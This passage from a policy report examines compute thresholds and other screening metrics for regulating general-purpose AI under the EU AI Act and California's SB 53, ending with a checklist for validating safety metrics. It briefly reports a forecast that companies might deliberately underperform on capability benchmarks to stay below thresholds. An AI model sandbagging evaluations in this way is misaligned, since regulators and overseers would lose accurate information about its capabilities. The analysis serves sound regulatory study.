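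The totals would count some people twice. If a model has 4.5 million users and 15 per cent of them also reach it through a second company, the reported figure would be about 5.2 million, above a threshold of 5 million. Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible overall, but they have no data on it. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the threshold, which would let officials check whether they are right.

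Reach, the number of people who use a model, indicates how many people a biased model would affect but not whether the model is biased. It could work well as a screen for harms that grow with the number of users. But it cannot be measured before release, and it would miss a dangerous model with a few hundred users, so it can supplement a compute threshold but not replace it.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual trigger" based on both a model's general capability and its results on safety benchmarks. To save money, every model would first take a cheap capability test and some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a minimum capability level, raised a warning in those checks, or were meant for sensitive fields such as medicine would take the expensive tests on cyberattacks and weapons.

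Using a first round of general tests to decide which models take the safety tests saves work, but it partly defeats the purpose of the safety tests. Vanschoren values safety benchmarks because they can identify dangerous models that are not especially capable in general. But a model with modest general ability that is unusually good at hacking could fall below the minimum level in the first round and never take the hacking test. When one test follows another in this way, their sensitivities multiply. If the first round lets through 80 per cent of the dangerous models and the second identifies 90 per cent of those, together they find 72 per cent.

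The Joint Research Centre published a third proposal, for a capability score, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The score would combine several benchmarks, weighted by principal component analysis, and be compared with a reference model's score. This would make the trigger a composite index. Principal component analysis gives the most weight to tests whose results vary together across models, which are not necessarily the tests that matter most for safety, so the score would need the same checks as an index of countries.

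### Compute used at run time

None of these laws sets a threshold for inference compute, the compute a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes this point about the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, but not from customers' use of the model.

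This matters for a screen because extra inference compute can make up for less training compute. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 FLOP in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The second model would fall below both the EU and Californian thresholds.

Adding inference compute to the total would not easily solve this, because the same model may use a thousand times as much of it for one customer as for another. A more practical rule would require developers of models already above a threshold to test them with at least as much inference compute as customers can buy. This would improve the reviews, but the screen would still miss the smaller model.

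### The review of the EU threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

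LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. It also reports that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

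The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendments did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Ansari's September paper still gives the threshold as 10^25, and no new figure seems to have been announced between then and early December 2026.

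The threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to mark a fixed level of capability, but rise as training runs grow if it is meant to pick out the leading models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This favours raising the threshold, although a model does not become less dangerous when others overtake it.

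If the threshold does not change, the number of models above it will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028 (a 90 per cent interval), with a median of 165. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the interval is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. Kumar and Manning projected the growth of total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

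For comparison, they report that Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. To reach 165 by the end of 2028, the number would have to grow by almost 60 per cent a year. At a steady rate, there would be about 65 models in December 2026. Checking the forecast against a new count will be hard because developers of closed models now rarely publish their training compute. Counts of 50 and 80 could reflect different guesses about the same models.

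The forecast also differs from the number of models that EU officials would have to supervise, because it includes models that nobody offers in the EU, and perhaps image and video generators that the rules for general-purpose models do not cover. It also leaves out modified versions made by other companies. Kumar and Manning expect their data to miss some models, especially those far smaller than the leading ones.

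If more models crossed a fixed threshold, the screen would become less precise unless the number of flagged models that merit scrutiny grew at the same rate. Suppose the low threshold in the constructed example flagged 160 models instead of 40, but the number correctly flagged rose only from 16 to 24. Precision would fall from 40 to 15 per cent.

A relative threshold would avoid most of this growth. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. This is within the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend, but the 90 per cent interval is wide, from 6 to 35. Developers would find a relative threshold harder to plan for than a fixed one, because a rival's larger training run could raise it while their own model was still in training.

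### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. A proxy ordinarily tracks what it stands for. Once people are rewarded for changing the proxy, they look for the easiest way to change it, and that may not affect what the proxy stands for.

Heim and Koessler think compute is relatively resistant to this, because a developer who trains a model with less compute will generally get a less capable model. Their reasoning does not apply to a developer who uses the same amount of compute but counts it differently.

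Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate practice problems for it with an older model. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the model falls below it if the rules leave out the practice problems. The developer then has a reason to argue for leaving them out, and to move more of the work into whatever the rules don't count.

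Researchers have predicted several other ways to stay below a threshold. Ansari lists four from earlier work: fine-tuning a smaller model that is already trained, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute at run time. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that companies might deliberately do badly on capability benchmarks. These are forecasts, not identified cases of a developer using the methods to avoid a law. Most of the methods also save money, so a company that fine-tunes a small model may not be trying to avoid the threshold, but the regulator's screen misses the model either way.

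In October 2022 the US government introduced a closely related rule, which restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a set processing performance and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then produced the A800 for the Chinese market, which had the same processing speed as its restricted A100 but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, Nvidia could legally sell the A800, which was still a powerful chip for training AI. The government dropped the transfer-rate condition a year later.

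Country indices have also come under pressure. In 2021, investigators hired by the World Bank found that its staff had improperly changed China's data in the 2018 edition of *Doing Business*, an index of business regulation, raising the country's rank from 85th to 78th. The bank ended the index the same year. An AI safety index that influenced investment or diplomacy could attract similar pressure, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

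Formal compliance with the new AI laws, where a company meets a rule's wording without reducing any risk, is still mostly a prediction. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking the promises in its own safety framework. The threat of a fine gives the framework some force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. An index that awarded a point for having a framework would give the same point to a demanding framework and an empty one.

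A regulator could look for gaming in the compute figures that developers report. Without gaming, the number of models should not drop suddenly at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If 12 models were just below the threshold and 4 just above it, in ranges where about 8 each would be normal, that would suggest developers were adjusting either their training or the figures they report. The regulator would have to inspect the records to find out which. Training smaller models may reduce the risk a little, but changing the reported figures does not.

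### A validation checklist

Anyone who wants to publish, quote or legislate with a safety metric can work through these steps in order.

1. **Write down the claim.** Say what the metric is for (selecting, comparing, setting a target or claiming an improvement), and which countries, companies or models and which period it covers.
2. **Define the outcome.** Describe the harm precisely enough that two people working separately would count the same events, and choose a denominator.
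3. **Sort the components.** Mark each one as a means, a background condition or an end. If none is an end, do not call the result a measure of safety.
4. **Trace the proxy.** List every step between the metric and the harm, and look for evidence on the weakest step.
5. **Check the entries.** Compare a random sample with the original documents.
6. **Check the arithmetic.** Recalculate the results with other scales, weights and formulas, and publish the range of ranks.
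7. **Test it against events.** Choose the edition, outcome and adjustments before looking at the results, and remove any component that already contains the outcome.
8. **Compare it with something simpler.** Find out whether income or the number of users would have predicted the outcome as well.
9. **Look for the evidence that the use requires.**
   - For a screen, estimate sensitivity and precision, and examine some unflagged cases.
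   - For a comparison, show that the gap is larger than the likely error and that the cases had similar exposure and reporting.
   - For a target, show that changing the metric changes the harm.
   - For a claim of improvement, estimate what would have happened anyway.
10. **Try to cheat.** Work out the cheapest way to improve the score without reducing harm, and close that route or watch for it.
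11. **Set a review date.** Decide in advance which result would lead to changing or abandoning the metric.
12. **Print the permitted use beside the score.** Name the uses that the evidence does not support as well.
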